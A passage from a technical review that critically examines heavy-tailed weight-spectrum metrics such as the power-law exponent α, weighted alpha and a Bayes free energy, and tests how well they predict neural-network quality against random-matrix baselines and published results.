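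The first row matters most for whether the tails are heavy, because a heavy tail is one that falls off more slowly than an exponential. In 302 layers the test could not distinguish a power law from an exponential, even though the procedure favours the power law by choosing λ_min to keep the part of the spectrum where a power law fits best. These tails may still be heavy, since a short tail can't provide much evidence either way. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that the data do not justify preferring a power law, which is a fair reading, but the counts do not show that power laws are wrong in these networks.

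Nor do they affect the comparison with the Marchenko–Pastur law or the shuffle test, since neither requires a power law.

### What exponent does an untrained layer get?

A fitting program returns an α even for pure noise. To see which values arise by chance, Mason-Williams and colleagues generated 10,000 untrained 512-by-512 layers and ran the fit on each. The median α was 9.0 and the average 11.0, with values from 3.5 to 57. In 16.6% of the layers, α fell between 2 and 6, the range that supposedly indicates good training. The share was about 17% for four other common ways of drawing the starting weights.

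The share depends on the layer, and was about 8% for a 768 by 768 layer from ViT and about 6% for a convolutional layer from ResNet34. All the matrices of one type came from the same distribution, so the spread in α within each type is entirely measurement error. The spectrum of such a matrix has no real tail, so the program fits the steep drop near the edge of the bulk, where small random fluctuations determine the slope.

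Mason-Williams and colleagues call this a core failing of the metric. It is a serious objection to the range of 2 to 6, but a weaker one to α itself. None of the 10,000 layers had an α below 3.5, so noise of this kind does not explain the values near 2.3 in AlexNet and VGG19. It is also unlikely to put a whole network in the range. For five such layers, assuming independence, the chance that all fall between 2 and 6 is about 1 in 8,000. The ambiguous cases are single layers with an α of roughly 3.5 to 6, and comparing their spectra with the Marchenko–Pastur law would resolve many of them.

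The last step of the procedure can make a network with many random-like layers look better than it is. Martin and Mahoney leave out layers with an α of 8 or more because such values indicate a poor fit or a random-like layer. The untrained 512 by 512 layers had a median α of 9.0, so more than half of them would be left out, and the average over the rest would necessarily be below 8. An average α is therefore hard to interpret without the number of layers left out.

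### The shape of the matrix

Even with perfect fits, exponents from matrices of different shapes would not be directly comparable, because the width of the Marchenko–Pastur band depends on the shape. Hu and colleagues give the example of the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, after training on pictures from 100 classes. Its matrix is 512 by 100, so Q is 5.12. If its weights were pure noise with variance 1, its eigenvalues would range from about 0.31 to 2.08, compared with 0 to 4 for a square matrix. A layer of this shape starts with a narrower spectrum and tends to get a larger α, which can make a well-trained layer look undertrained.

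Their correction, called FARMS, cuts every matrix into overlapping pieces with the same ratio of rows to columns, usually squares. For a fully connected layer, it computes the eigenvalues of each piece, pools them, and fits one exponent to the pooled spectrum. For a convolutional layer, it fits several exponents and averages them. In the last layers of ResNet34 and VGG16, the usual method gave a larger α than well-trained layers typically have, and FARMS gave estimates closer to the expected values.

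That agreement is weak evidence, because it assumes that these layers are well trained and that well-trained layers have a small α. No one knows the correct exponent of a real layer, so Hu and colleagues also tested the correction in methods that use α to adjust training or remove weights. The methods worked better with it in most of their experiments. This is stronger evidence that FARMS is useful in practice than that it measures a true exponent.

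The bias follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law, and it is a reason to be cautious when comparing networks with different designs. Networks with the same design have weight matrices of the same shapes, so the bias largely cancels when only their training differs.

FARMS makes different layers easier to compare, but cutting up a matrix can hide weak structure that the full matrix would reveal. A signal produces a spike only if its strength exceeds 1/√Q, which is about 0.44 for the 512 by 100 matrix but 1 for a square piece of 100 by 100. A signal spread evenly over the rows has the same strength in each piece as in the whole, so a signal of strength 0.7 would stand out in the full spectrum but disappear into the bulk of every piece.

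### Does the exact form matter?

Martin and Mahoney have an answer to the failed tests. They wrote in 2021 that the precise form of the tail is "less relevant" to them, and that they fit power laws, sometimes truncated ones, for simplicity. They need a reproducible number that describes the shape of a spectrum. Their critics Thamm and colleagues accept α as a heuristic tool for characterizing spectra, and deny only that it is a genuine property of the tail.

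The reply works for the claim that networks with a smaller α generalize better, since that claim does not depend on the exact form of the tail. The measurements would still have to be consistent, using the same software and the same treatment of convolutional layers on matrices of similar shape, and each tail would need enough eigenvalues. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite a minimum of 50 as a rule of thumb, and found that many layers in one of their experiments had fewer. Differences in α between networks would also have to exceed the fitting error, which is a few tenths for a tail of 50 eigenvalues.

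Other claims need a real power law. One is the step from α to the tail index μ and its universality classes. Thamm and colleagues point out that without power-law tails, it is unclear whether trained layers belong to any family of heavy-tailed random matrices. Another is that correlations exist at every scale, because a cutoff or a changing slope introduces a scale. The argument from infinite moments for treating α = 2 as special also requires a power law that continues forever, since with an exponential cutoff the mean and variance are finite for every α.

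If α is only a summary statistic, it also loses its advantage over simpler ones. The stable rank, for example, also does not depend on the overall size of the weights, and it requires no lower limit or fit. Using α would then be justified only if it predicted something that such measures miss.

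## Do smaller exponents go with better models?

The best-known evidence that the exponent predicts quality comes from networks that other people had trained and published. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020; published in *Nature Communications* in 2021), Martin, Peng and Mahoney computed four metrics from the networks' weights and compared them with the accuracies their makers had reported.

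Two of the four are scale metrics. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of a layer's squared weights, and the squared spectral norm is its largest eigenvalue, λ_max. (Martin and colleagues take the eigenvalues of WᵀW without dividing by N, which changes λ_max but not α.) They average the logarithm of each over the layers. The other two metrics combine size with shape. Weighted alpha is the average over the layers of

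α · log₁₀ λ_max

and the α-norm raises every eigenvalue to the power α, adds them up and takes the logarithm. A smaller value of any of the four should mean a lower test error.

### Four series of image classifiers

The main comparison covers four series of image classifiers. The models in each series share a design and differ mainly in depth. ResNet-1K is a larger collection of ResNets from a separate source. The table gives R², the share of the variation in test error that a linear fit on the metric explains.

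| Series | Networks | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Log α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Weighted alpha does well in every series, but the log spectral norm, which requires no power-law fit, does better on VGG and DenseNet. Weighted alpha has a clear advantage only in the 19 ResNets.

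The table omits the plain average of α. Martin and colleagues explain that it predicts trends within such series less well, especially when depth changes, and recommend it for spotting badly trained networks instead. The high R² values are therefore not direct evidence that a smaller exponent means a better network.

Depth alone could also account for much of the agreement. ResNets come in versions with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers. In the list that Martin and Mahoney published in 2019, accuracy rises with each increase in depth, from 70.5% to 78.7%, so any metric that merely shrinks as networks get deeper would rank all five correctly. Weighted alpha makes one mistake, placing the 34-layer network ahead of the 50-layer one.

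That list also shows why weighted alpha cannot replace α. It is −0.67 for the 101-layer ResNet and −1.11 for the 152-layer one. The average can be negative only if some layers have λ_max below 1, which makes the logarithm negative. In those layers, a heavier tail makes the network look worse. For example, if λ_max is 0.1, reducing α from 3 to 2 raises the layer's contribution from −3 to −2.

### The wider survey

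Martin and colleagues then extended the comparison to 27 combinations of network design and dataset. Weighted alpha has a higher R² than the log spectral norm in 18 of them and a lower one in the other nine. Some of the gaps are large in each direction. For ShuffleNet, a family of small networks designed for phones, weighted alpha reaches 0.80, against 0.06 for the spectral norm. For a separate set of 12 VGG networks, it reaches only 0.27, against 0.75. For ResNets trained to recognise bird species, it reaches 0.08, against 0.95, and ranks the networks in the wrong direction.

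The survey's overall average is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Its summary includes only designs in which the metrics were positively correlated with test error, and this selection partly determined the direction of the result. Martin and colleagues also removed two networks as outliers after looking at the plots, and dropped one series that showed no trend with the norms.

The 2019 study had already reported counterexamples. In three versions of FDMobileNet, another small design, accuracy rises from 44% to 56% to 65%, while weighted alpha rises from 6.40 to 7.01 to 7.10. Seven versions of a design called MeNet show no pattern.

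Comparisons between designs are even less reliable. In DenseNets, α varies erratically from layer to layer and reaches about 8, whereas in the large fully connected layers of VGG networks it is between 2 and 2.5. Yet the DenseNets in the 2019 list are all more accurate than the plain VGG networks. Martin and colleagues suggest that DenseNets have too many connections and poorly optimized layers. They also advise caution in using any of these metrics to compare very different designs.

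### Scale collapse

GPT and GPT2-small are early OpenAI language models with the same number of layers. GPT2-small was trained on more and better text, and it writes much better. GPT nevertheless scores better on all four metrics. Its weighted alpha is 7.01, compared with 9.62 for GPT2-small and 7.17 for GPT2-xl, the largest and best model of the series.

Martin and colleagues attribute this to scale collapse, in which some layers change sharply in size while the others barely change. Many of GPT's layers have an unusually small λ_max. Because weighted alpha multiplies α by the logarithm of λ_max, these layers score well even if their tails are light. For example, a layer with α = 6 and λ_max = 10 contributes 6, while one with α = 3.5 and λ_max = 1,000 contributes 10.5.

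The plain average of α correctly ranks GPT2-small as better than GPT. Exponents reach 12 in GPT but only about 6 in GPT2-small. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two models, which a random guess would get right half the time. The fitting method also measures the highest exponents poorly, although a large α can still be a useful warning when its exact value is unreliable.

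Among the larger GPT2 models, weighted alpha becomes the better metric. It falls as expected, from 9.74 for the medium model to 7.67 for the large one and 7.17 for the extra-large one. The average α shows almost no trend, with values of 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81. Anyone choosing between the metrics therefore has to know already whether the models are well trained.

The results are more mixed for a compressed version of a 20-layer ResNet. Compression lowered the network's accuracy from 91.45% to 91.02%, but it also lowered the spectral norms, which should have indicated an improvement. The average α was smaller in the original, as the theory predicts, but the exponents of individual layers did not differ systematically. Two layers had exponents far above 6 in the original but not in the compressed network. Martin and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that compression had improved those layers,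 even though overall accuracy fell slightly.

### The contest networks

In a 2020 machine-learning contest, entrants had to devise measures that predict how well networks generalize. In 2021 Martin and Mahoney analysed about 150 networks from two of the contest's tasks. The first task has 96 networks similar to VGG, trained on small colour pictures. The second has 54 networks of another design, trained on photographs of house numbers. The networks form ten groups, each made up of networks with the same depth.

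Networks within a group differ in batch size, weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights), and dropout (which switches off random units during training). Some groups vary only two of these settings, and the groups in the first task also vary the width of some layers. The design is far from perfect, but it removes the largest confounder in the published series.

Martin and Mahoney measured agreement between each metric and accuracy with Kendall's τ. This is the share of network pairs that the two rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that smaller values of the metric go with higher accuracy. The table averages τ over the groups of each task. Fit distance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the tail and the fitted power law.

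| Metric | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| α | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Weighted alpha | 0.11 | −0.53 |
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Log Frobenius norm | 0.07 | −0.57 |
| Fit distance | −0.22 | −0.66 |

α has the predicted sign in all ten groups, which no other metric in the table achieves. Its averages mean that the more accurate network has the smaller α in about 70% of pairs in the first task and about 80% in the second. In several groups of the first task, networks that fitted their training examples better did worse on new ones. Training accuracy would have been misleading there, while α still pointed in the right direction. This is the best correlational evidence for α itself.

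The relationship is uneven, though. In one group of the first task, τ is only −0.10, which means the smaller exponent goes with the better model in 55% of pairs. In another, R² is 0.88 but τ is only −0.48. This odd combination may arise because a single setting splits the networks into two clumps. If α separated two equal clumps perfectly but ordered the networks randomly within each, τ would be about −0.5. In that case, α would reflect only one large difference in training, not finer ones.

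In the second task, the Frobenius norm does almost as well as α, and the fit distance does slightly better. In one of the task's groups, only dropout and weight decay vary, and α, weighted alpha, the Frobenius norm and the fit distance all have a τ of −0.87. The most likely reason is that all four change with the same training settings.

Another weakness is that Martin and Mahoney introduced the average α and the fit distance as measures of quality after a preliminary look at these same networks. Their result is therefore a promising hypothesis that needs testing on networks they had not examined.

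### When pooling reverses the trend

In the second task, α falls as accuracy rises within each group, but rises with accuracy when all the groups are pooled. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Six imaginary networks show how it happens.

| Network | Accuracy | α | log₁₀ λ_max | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow A | 84% | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.90 |
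| Shallow B | 82% | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4.20 |
| Shallow C | 80% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.50 |
| Deep A | 94% | 3.6 | 0.9 | 3.24 |
| Deep B | 92% | 3.8 | 0.9 | 3.42 |
| Deep C | 90% | 4.0 | 0.9 | 3.60 |

Between two networks of the same depth, the one with the smaller α is always more accurate. But every deep network has both a larger α and a higher accuracy than every shallow one, so someone who chose the network with the smallest α from all six would pick Shallow A, which is ten percentage points less accurate than Deep A.

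Weighted alpha, which multiplies α by log λ_max, ranks all six networks correctly. The deep networks have smaller eigenvalues, so the multiplication moves their scores below those of the shallow ones without changing the order within each depth. The same happens in the contest's second task, where more accurate groups have smaller spectral norms, so weighting by the norm corrects α's error.

Within the contest's groups, however, the spectral norm tends to rise with accuracy, so the correction works against α. Suppose its logarithms for Shallow A, B and C were 1.8, 1.65 and 1.5. Their weighted alphas would be 4.68, 4.62 and 4.50, so A, the best of the three, would look worst. This explains the contest's first task, where weighted alpha has almost no relation to accuracy in most groups. In one group it rises with accuracy (τ = 0.70), although α falls. Martin and Mahoney suggest that correcting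 for the paradox explains why weighted alpha worked on published networks. That is plausible for series that differ mainly in depth, but the first task shows that weighted alpha can lose the information that α provides.

### Test error or generalization gap?

The generalization gap is a network's test error, meaning its error on new data, minus its training error. A measure can predict this gap well and still rank a worse network above a better one. For example, a network with a training error of 10% and a gap of 5 points has a test error of 15%. A network with a training error of 2% and a gap of 8 points is better despite its larger gap, because its test error is 10%.

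The distinction often matters little for image classifiers, because many of them fit their training examples almost perfectly. Language models usually do not, so *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) tested 28 metrics against both quantities. Martin and Mahoney co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check of their theory.

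Yang and colleagues trained 360 models to translate German into English. They varied the learning rate, width, depth and number of training sentence pairs, which ranged from 160,000 to 2.56 million. They measured quality by the BLEU score, which compares a machine's translation with a human one. For each model, they calculated how well each metric tracked the BLEU score across passes through the training data.

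Metrics from the weight spectrum mostly tracked translation quality, while norms mostly tracked the generalization gap. The 2023 conference version by Yang and colleagues, *Test Accuracy vs. Generalization Gap*, ranked 28 metrics on both. α came eighth for quality and 21st for the gap. The log spectral norm came last for quality and third for the gap. Weighted alpha came 11th for quality.

α's eighth place supports the idea that it contains some information about model quality, but simpler measures did better. The stable rank, which requires no fitting, came seventh. The decay rate of an exponential curve fitted to the spectrum came first, and an exponential does not have a heavy tail.

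This decay rate also depends on the size of the weights, although Yang and colleagues class it as a shape metric. Doubling every weight quadruples the eigenvalues and cuts the rate to a quarter. If weights grow while a translation model improves, the rate falls and the spectral norm rises. The test counts a metric as correct only when it falls as quality rises, so the same growth could rank the decay rate first and the spectral norm last. Yang and colleagues argue against just reversing the sign of the norms, because in other experiments the norms fall as quality rises. That is a good reason to distrust both the norms and the decay rate.

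Rank correlation over time is also an easy test to pass. Translation quality generally improves during training, so any quantity that moves steadily in one direction will correlate with it, including the number of passes through the training data. A metric can therefore score high on this test even if it can't be used to tell which of two finished models is better.

Yang and colleagues therefore also varied one setting at a time. When they varied the amount of training data, several spectral metrics ranked the models almost perfectly. This fits the claim that correlations in the data produce the heavy tail. But the training runs they plot all last about 20 passes through the data, so models with more data presumably also took more training steps, which could explain the differences in their spectra instead.

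The trend reversed again when they included models with very large learning rates. Across the full set of models, smaller values of the spectral metrics they plotted went with lower BLEU scores. They respond that the theory is meant for well-trained models, and that badly trained ones can distort the comparison. But the 2021 study of published networks recommends the average α for telling badly trained networks from good ones. Both uses may work in some cases, but a metric that needs no data loses much of its appeal if someone must first use data to check that it applies.

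Yang and colleagues examined 51 published language models from eight series. They assumed that larger models are better and tested whether each metric ranked the models by size, without measuring the models' errors. Spectral metrics generally did this better than norms. The stable rank was an exception because it grows with the matrix. No metric correlated particularly strongly with size. In a set of 24 small versions of the language model BERT, the decay rate from a truncated power-law fit correctly ranked wider models higher, but it also ranked shallower models higher, which are worse.

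### Could the training settings explain both?

A training setting such as batch size can affect the exponent and the accuracy separately. The two will then be correlated even if the exponent has no effect on accuracy and contains no information about the network beyond its training settings. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment to address this problem. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings, and tested 40 measures of generalization.

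One of their calculations shows how misleading a pooled correlation can be. They considered an imaginary measure that captures a network's depth and is otherwise random. Over the whole collection, its τ with the generalization gap was 0.362, which looks respectable. When they compared only networks that differed in one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings, the score fell to 0.11.

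This method reveals when a measure responds to only a single setting, but it does not fully remove the common cause, because changing the batch size alone can still affect both the metric and the accuracy. Jiang and colleagues call their approach a small step towards identifying causes, and they add a statistical test of whether a measure still predicts the gap once the settings are known. The contest study did not apply such a test to α.

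Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging across settings because an average hides the problem with a theory that works in most settings but fails completely in one. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of training runs and judged each measure by its worst setting. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction.

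Neither study appears to have tested α. Jiang and colleagues name families of measures that include norms, margins and the sharpness of the solution that training finds, but no exponent of a spectrum, and Dziugaite and colleagues built on that collection. Martin and Mahoney wrote in 2021 that nobody had previously used the average α as a measure of quality. The failures in the two studies therefore do not count directly against α. *Position* (2025) has since argued that many generalization measures are fragile, which makes tests by outside groups more important.

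α would also fail the standard set by Dziugaite and colleagues. It nearly fails in one contest group and trends in the wrong direction across pooled networks of different depths. That standard is strict, and a metric can be useful without meeting it. The evidence supports using α only to compare networks of the same design and depth, trained with ordinary settings, when no test data are available. Even then, it will often rank two networks wrongly.

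Rank correlations also give little information about how serious those mistakes are. Ranking two networks in the wrong order counts the same whether their accuracies differ by 0.1 percentage points or by ten. Someone choosing a network would find it more useful to know how much accuracy they would lose by picking the one with the smallest α.

Training many copies of one network with identical settings but different random starting weights would rule out the settings as an explanation. If the copies with smaller exponents were still more accurate, α would contain information about quality that the settings do not. Altering the layers of a trained network would test the connection more directly.

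## Why might the spectrum predict quality at all?

The correlations between spectra and accuracy would be easier to trust if they followed from a theory of learning. A theory would also show when a metric should fail. Martin, Mahoney and their co-authors have tried several times to derive the link, and these attempts differ on which spectrum is best.

### Layer quality as agreement with a student

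In *SETOL*, Martin and Christopher Hinrichs adapt a model that physicists developed in the 1980s and 1990s to study learning. A teacher network labels examples, and a student network learns to reproduce the labels. In the simplest version, each network is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1, the inputs are random, and the output is their weighted sum. The student's expected error is then 1 − R, where R is the overlap between the student's weights s and the teacher's weights t:

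R = s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + …

A student with an overlap R of 0.9 has an error of 0.1. The quality is the average of R over all the students that training might produce.

Martin and Hinrichs replace the lists with matrices and use the trained layer as the teacher. The students are random matrices whose spectra have the same limiting shape as the trained layer's. The overlap becomes the matrix SᵀT/N, and the layer quality is roughly the average size of this matrix. The quality of the network is the product of the qualities of its layers.

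In the original model, the teacher is always right, but here the teacher is the network being examined, which may be wrong. A layer that has memorized quirks of its training data could still agree closely with students built to resemble it. Martin and Hinrichs concede that a naive student–teacher procedure may fail in such cases, for example in grokking networks that do well only on their training examples. So layer quality can indicate accuracy only if the network has already learned something general, which is what the metric was meant to test.

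Turning the average into a formula requires several more assumptions. The layers are linear and independent of one another, the matrices are very large, and only the directions in the tail matter. The inputs are uncorrelated noise, so the correlations in real data enter only through the measured spectrum. The squared quality is then a sum over the tail eigenvalues,

Q² = G(λ₁) + G(λ₂) + …

where the function G depends on which mathematical model one chooses for the tail.

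The model chosen for the tail largely determines the resulting measure of quality. If the tail is modeled as a set of separate spikes, the quality is the Frobenius norm of the tail. A model suited to α = 2 gives approximately the largest eigenvalue, and a model for exponents of 2 or less leads to weighted alpha. To reach α itself, Martin and Hinrichs add the observation that the largest eigenvalue tends to rise as α falls in trained networks. This relationship has no general basis, because α does not depend on the overall size of the weights.

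Another problem is that the direction of the effect varies. In the derivation, quality rises with the largest eigenvalue. Accuracy also rose with it within most groups of the contest networks, but in the published series of image classifiers, accuracy was higher when spectral norms were smaller.

### Why α = 2?

*SETOL* introduces a second condition for an ideal layer, which is that the logarithms of the tail eigenvalues add up to zero:

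ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … = 0

Equivalently, the tail eigenvalues multiply to 1. The condition arises because the derivation switches from averaging over weight matrices to averaging over the correlation matrices SᵀS/N. This introduces a factor that depends on the product of the eigenvalues and disappears when that product is 1. Martin and Hinrichs compare the switch to one step of the renormalization group, a technique from physics that replaces a complicated system with a simpler one that behaves the same at large scales.

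They conjecture that a layer is ideal when α is about 2, the logarithms add up to zero, and the tail directions carry what generalizes. They also conjecture that if every layer is ideal, the network has the lowest error possible for its design and data.

The derivation does not select α = 2. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge that their theory does not require this value for the best quality, and that it comes from observations of good networks. A short calculation shows that the two conditions are separate. In a pure power-law tail that starts at λ_min, the average logarithm is

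ln λ_min + 1/(α − 1)

This is zero for α = 2 if the tail starts at 0.37, and for α = 3 if it starts at 0.61. A layer with any exponent can therefore meet the condition if its eigenvalues have the right overall size, which depends on how one normalizes the weights.

The case for α = 2 therefore rests on an empirical coincidence. The power-law fit and the logarithm condition each imply a starting point for the tail. Martin and Hinrichs report that in a small three-layer network, the two conditions converged during training and met at the point beyond which accuracy began to fall. They report that both conditions hold together in many published networks, including VGG, ResNet, Llama and Falcon models. Because neither condition implies the other, this agreement would be remarkable if other groups reproduced it. However, Martin and Hinrichs also find that the logarithm condition often holds fairly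 well in layers with α below 2, which they consider overfitted, so the condition doesn't mark 2 as a boundary.

Martin and Hinrichs have some experimental support for treating exponents below 2 as a warning. In the language model Llama-65b, many layers have an α above 6 and a few have an α below 2. They suspect that the layers below 2 are compensating for the many that learned little. They imitated this in their small network by reducing the number of weights that training could adjust, and the layer that had to do most of the learning developed an exponent below 2. This result connects very small exponents with overloaded layers, but it does not show that accuracy peaks at 2.

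### Where the tails could come from

In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) examine where the heavy tails come from in the first place. They set aside two common explanations because both imply heavy-tailed individual weights, which well-trained networks usually don't have. The first is that the weights are independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. The second is a mechanism that the mathematician Harry Kesten analysed in 1973, in which repeated multiplication by random factors occasionally produces enormous values, as can happen when training is close to unstable.

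A more popular explanation is that networks inherit the tail from their data. Correlations in large image and text datasets often follow power laws, and Hodgkinson and colleagues show that such a power law can pass to the network with its exponent unchanged. But different designs trained on the same data have different exponents, so the data can't be the only source.

They therefore propose that three factors combine: correlations in the data, a low "temperature" (little randomness late in training), and structure in the network. The network's feature matrix records how similar the training examples are in the network's representation, and the network's design restricts the directions that this matrix's eigenvectors can take. In an unrestricted random matrix, eigenvalues repel one another, which keeps the spectrum compact. Restricting the eigenvectors weakens this repulsion, so the eigenvalues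 can spread out.

The model expresses this with one factor for each pair of eigenvalues in their joint probability density,

|λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N)

where N is here the number of eigenvalues and κ measures the total repulsion. Consider a 1,000 by 1,000 feature matrix made of blocks of 10 by 10. With no restrictions, κ is 1,000 and every pair repels at full strength. If only the blocks on the diagonal are non-zero, κ is about 9, and if the whole matrix is diagonal, it is 0.

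When κ stays finite as the matrix grows, the limiting spectrum is the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution. The name comes from physics, where eigenvalues are treated as particles that repel each other, and heat makes the repulsion matter less. The distribution has two shape parameters, κ and the ratio of columns to rows, γ = 1/Q. It becomes the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law as κ goes to infinity, and its upper tail gets longer as κ falls, even if no individual entry of the matrix is extreme.

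This mechanism is hard to reconcile with the ordinary repulsion that Thamm and colleagues found between neighbouring singular values in trained layers. With κ = 2 and 1,000 eigenvalues, the exponent κ/N is only 0.002, so neighbours would hardly repel. The distribution could still describe the histogram well, but weak repulsion would be a doubtful explanation for its shape.

Is this tail heavy? For feature matrices it can be a true power law. For weight matrices, the density far out in the tail is proportional to

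λ^(k − 1) · e^(−βλ), with k = (κ/2)(1 + 1/γ)

where β sets the scale of the eigenvalues. The exponential factor eventually dominates, so this is not a heavy tail in the strict sense. Nor does the formula contain a fixed exponent of 2 or 3. On logarithmic axes the slope steepens steadily, and a fitted α would depend on where the fit begins. This agrees with the steepening slopes that Thamm and colleagues measured. But it also means that α would summarize a curved tail instead of measuring a constant of the layer.

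Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted the distribution to layers of a small AlexNet trained with different batch sizes, and κ ranged from infinity to 0.001, so κ depends on the training procedure as well as the design. They suggest that more structure, and therefore a heavier tail, could mean a better model, but they say it is premature to link κ precisely to generalization.

### From marginal likelihood to a free energy

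Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), again including Mahoney, try to supply that link in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. Their argument has four steps.

1. Divide the network into its last layer of weights, W, and everything before it. The earlier part turns each input into a list of features, and the last layer combines the features into outputs.
2. Judge the features by their marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the correct training outputs, averaged over random last-layer weights drawn from a bell curve. Good features give a high probability because many settings of the last layer come close to the right answers. The negative logarithm of this probability is the Bayes free energy, so lower is better.
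3. Assume that the real last layer fits the training outputs exactly, with the smallest weights that can do so. The outputs and W then determine everything about the features that the free energy depends on.
4. Drop the terms that depend only on the training data, since they are the same for all networks trained on those data.

With A for the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and G for their geometric mean, the result is

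F = (r/2)·A − ½ ln G + ½ ln(2π/r)

where r, the regularizer, expresses how small the weights are expected to be. The first term penalizes features that need large weights to produce the right outputs. The second penalizes very small weights, because features that need so little weighting could just as easily have produced many other outputs, which leaves less probability for the correct ones.

The derivation rests on strict assumptions. It applies to regression with a squared error, whereas the networks in the main tests are classifiers and language models. It requires an exact fit to the training data, which large language models generally do not achieve. It also requires the features to have no more independent directions than there are outputs. Wilson and colleagues use a second version of the formula for language models, which have more outputs than features. They note that the derivation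 of this version does not allow comparisons between networks with different numbers of features, though they apply it to models of very different sizes.

### How well does the free energy rank networks?

For finished networks, Wilson and colleagues set r to the value that minimizes the free energy F, which depends only on the network's own weights. They calculated rank correlations between F and accuracy, where −1 means that lower F always goes with higher accuracy. The correlation was −0.71 for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, −0.66 for six Pythia language models predicting the last word of a passage, and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 language models on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

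With only six models, the language results are weak evidence. Random rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong in the predicted direction about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5. The models also range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters in Pythia and from 2 billion to 397 billion in Qwen3.5, and sorting them by size would probably predict accuracy at least as well.

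The ImageNet result covers more networks, but it leaves out vision transformers and networks that apply dropout just before the last layer, two kinds for which the free energy did not work. The table compares the free energy with older metrics. The predicted sign is negative in every column.

| Networks | Free energy | α | Weighted alpha | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, VGG and DenseNet, older weights | 0.48 | 0.54 | −0.87 | −0.89 |
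| Current weights, excluding the two problem groups | −0.71 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.66 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.07 | −0.31 |

No metric has the right sign in all four rows. On the older networks, the earlier scale metrics do much better than the free energy, which fails mainly because of VGG, a family that uses dropout. On current networks, the order reverses. The Frobenius norm perfectly ranked the ResNets with their older weights, but with newer weights for the same designs, its correlation with accuracy is 0.50, in the wrong direction. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the newer weights, which their makers tuned carefully for accuracy, may be over-regularized.

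They also offer explanations for the excluded groups. Dropout may prevent complex correlations from forming in the last layer, and vision transformers may not divide neatly into features and a last layer. Neither explanation is fully convincing. The language models are also transformers, and within one family of vision transformers, Swin, the correlation is fairly strong at −0.83. Until someone tests these explanations on new networks, the correlation of −0.71 describes a selected group of networks.

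### Does the free energy favour heavy tails?

At the best value of r, which is 1/A, the formula simplifies to

F = 1.42 + ½ ln(A/G)

The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, and the two are equal only when all the eigenvalues are equal. A perfectly flat spectrum therefore gets the best possible score.

Suppose one layer has eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1) and another has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 3.7). Both have an arithmetic mean of 1, but their geometric means are 1 and about 0.25, so the second layer scores about 0.70 worse. But the second layer is the one that looks like heavy-tailed self-regularization, with a single large eigenvalue and a low stable rank.

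Power-law spectra lead to the same conclusion. If a whole spectrum followed a pure power law, the penalty ½ ln(A/G) would be about 0.04 for α = 4, 0.10 for α = 3 and 0.22 for α = 2.5, and it would grow without limit as α approached 2, the ideal exponent in *SETOL*. Real spectra are finite, so the penalty stays finite, but it still rises as α falls toward 2.

The free energy also depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues, which don't affect α. Changing one of the 0.1s in the second layer to 0.001 worsens the layer's score by another 0.56 without changing the upper tail. A good ranking by free energy could therefore depend little on the tail.

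Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that a flat spectrum is the minimum, but call it trivial and look for heavy tails among more realistic spectra. They assume that the spectra of trained layers follow the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution and prove a theorem about its parameters when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. For a fixed κ, the free energy has a single minimum at a certain ratio κ/β. Once the ratio is at this optimum, increasing κ always lowers the free energy. They call the ratio a measure of heaviness because raising κ or lowering β, with the other held constant, moves more of the spectrum to high values.

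But this kind of heaviness is mostly size. Changing β alone multiplies every eigenvalue by the same constant, which has no effect on α. The average eigenvalue of the distribution is

κ / (2γβ)

so fixing the ratio κ/β fixes the average. What remains is the shape, which one can check from the formulas that Wilson and colleagues give for the average and the average square. They imply that the variance divided by the squared average is

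γ(1 + 2/κ)

For γ = 0.5, this relative spread is 1.5 when κ = 1, 0.6 when κ = 10, and 0.5 when κ is infinite. Increasing κ at a fixed ratio therefore makes the spectrum narrower and its tail lighter. By the theorem, the eigenvalues have a best size, and at this size a lighter tail is better. As κ goes to infinity, the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law, the spectrum of pure noise.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this limit in an appendix. They answer that random weights generally can't fit a complex training set, so a trained layer can't reach the limit. Among the spectra that do fit, the free energy favours the one closest to the limit. On this account, fitting the data forces a spectrum away from noise, and the best network is the one that departs least. That could explain why trained networks have long tails, but it contradicts the idea that, among trained networks, a heavier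 tail is better.

### Following networks through training

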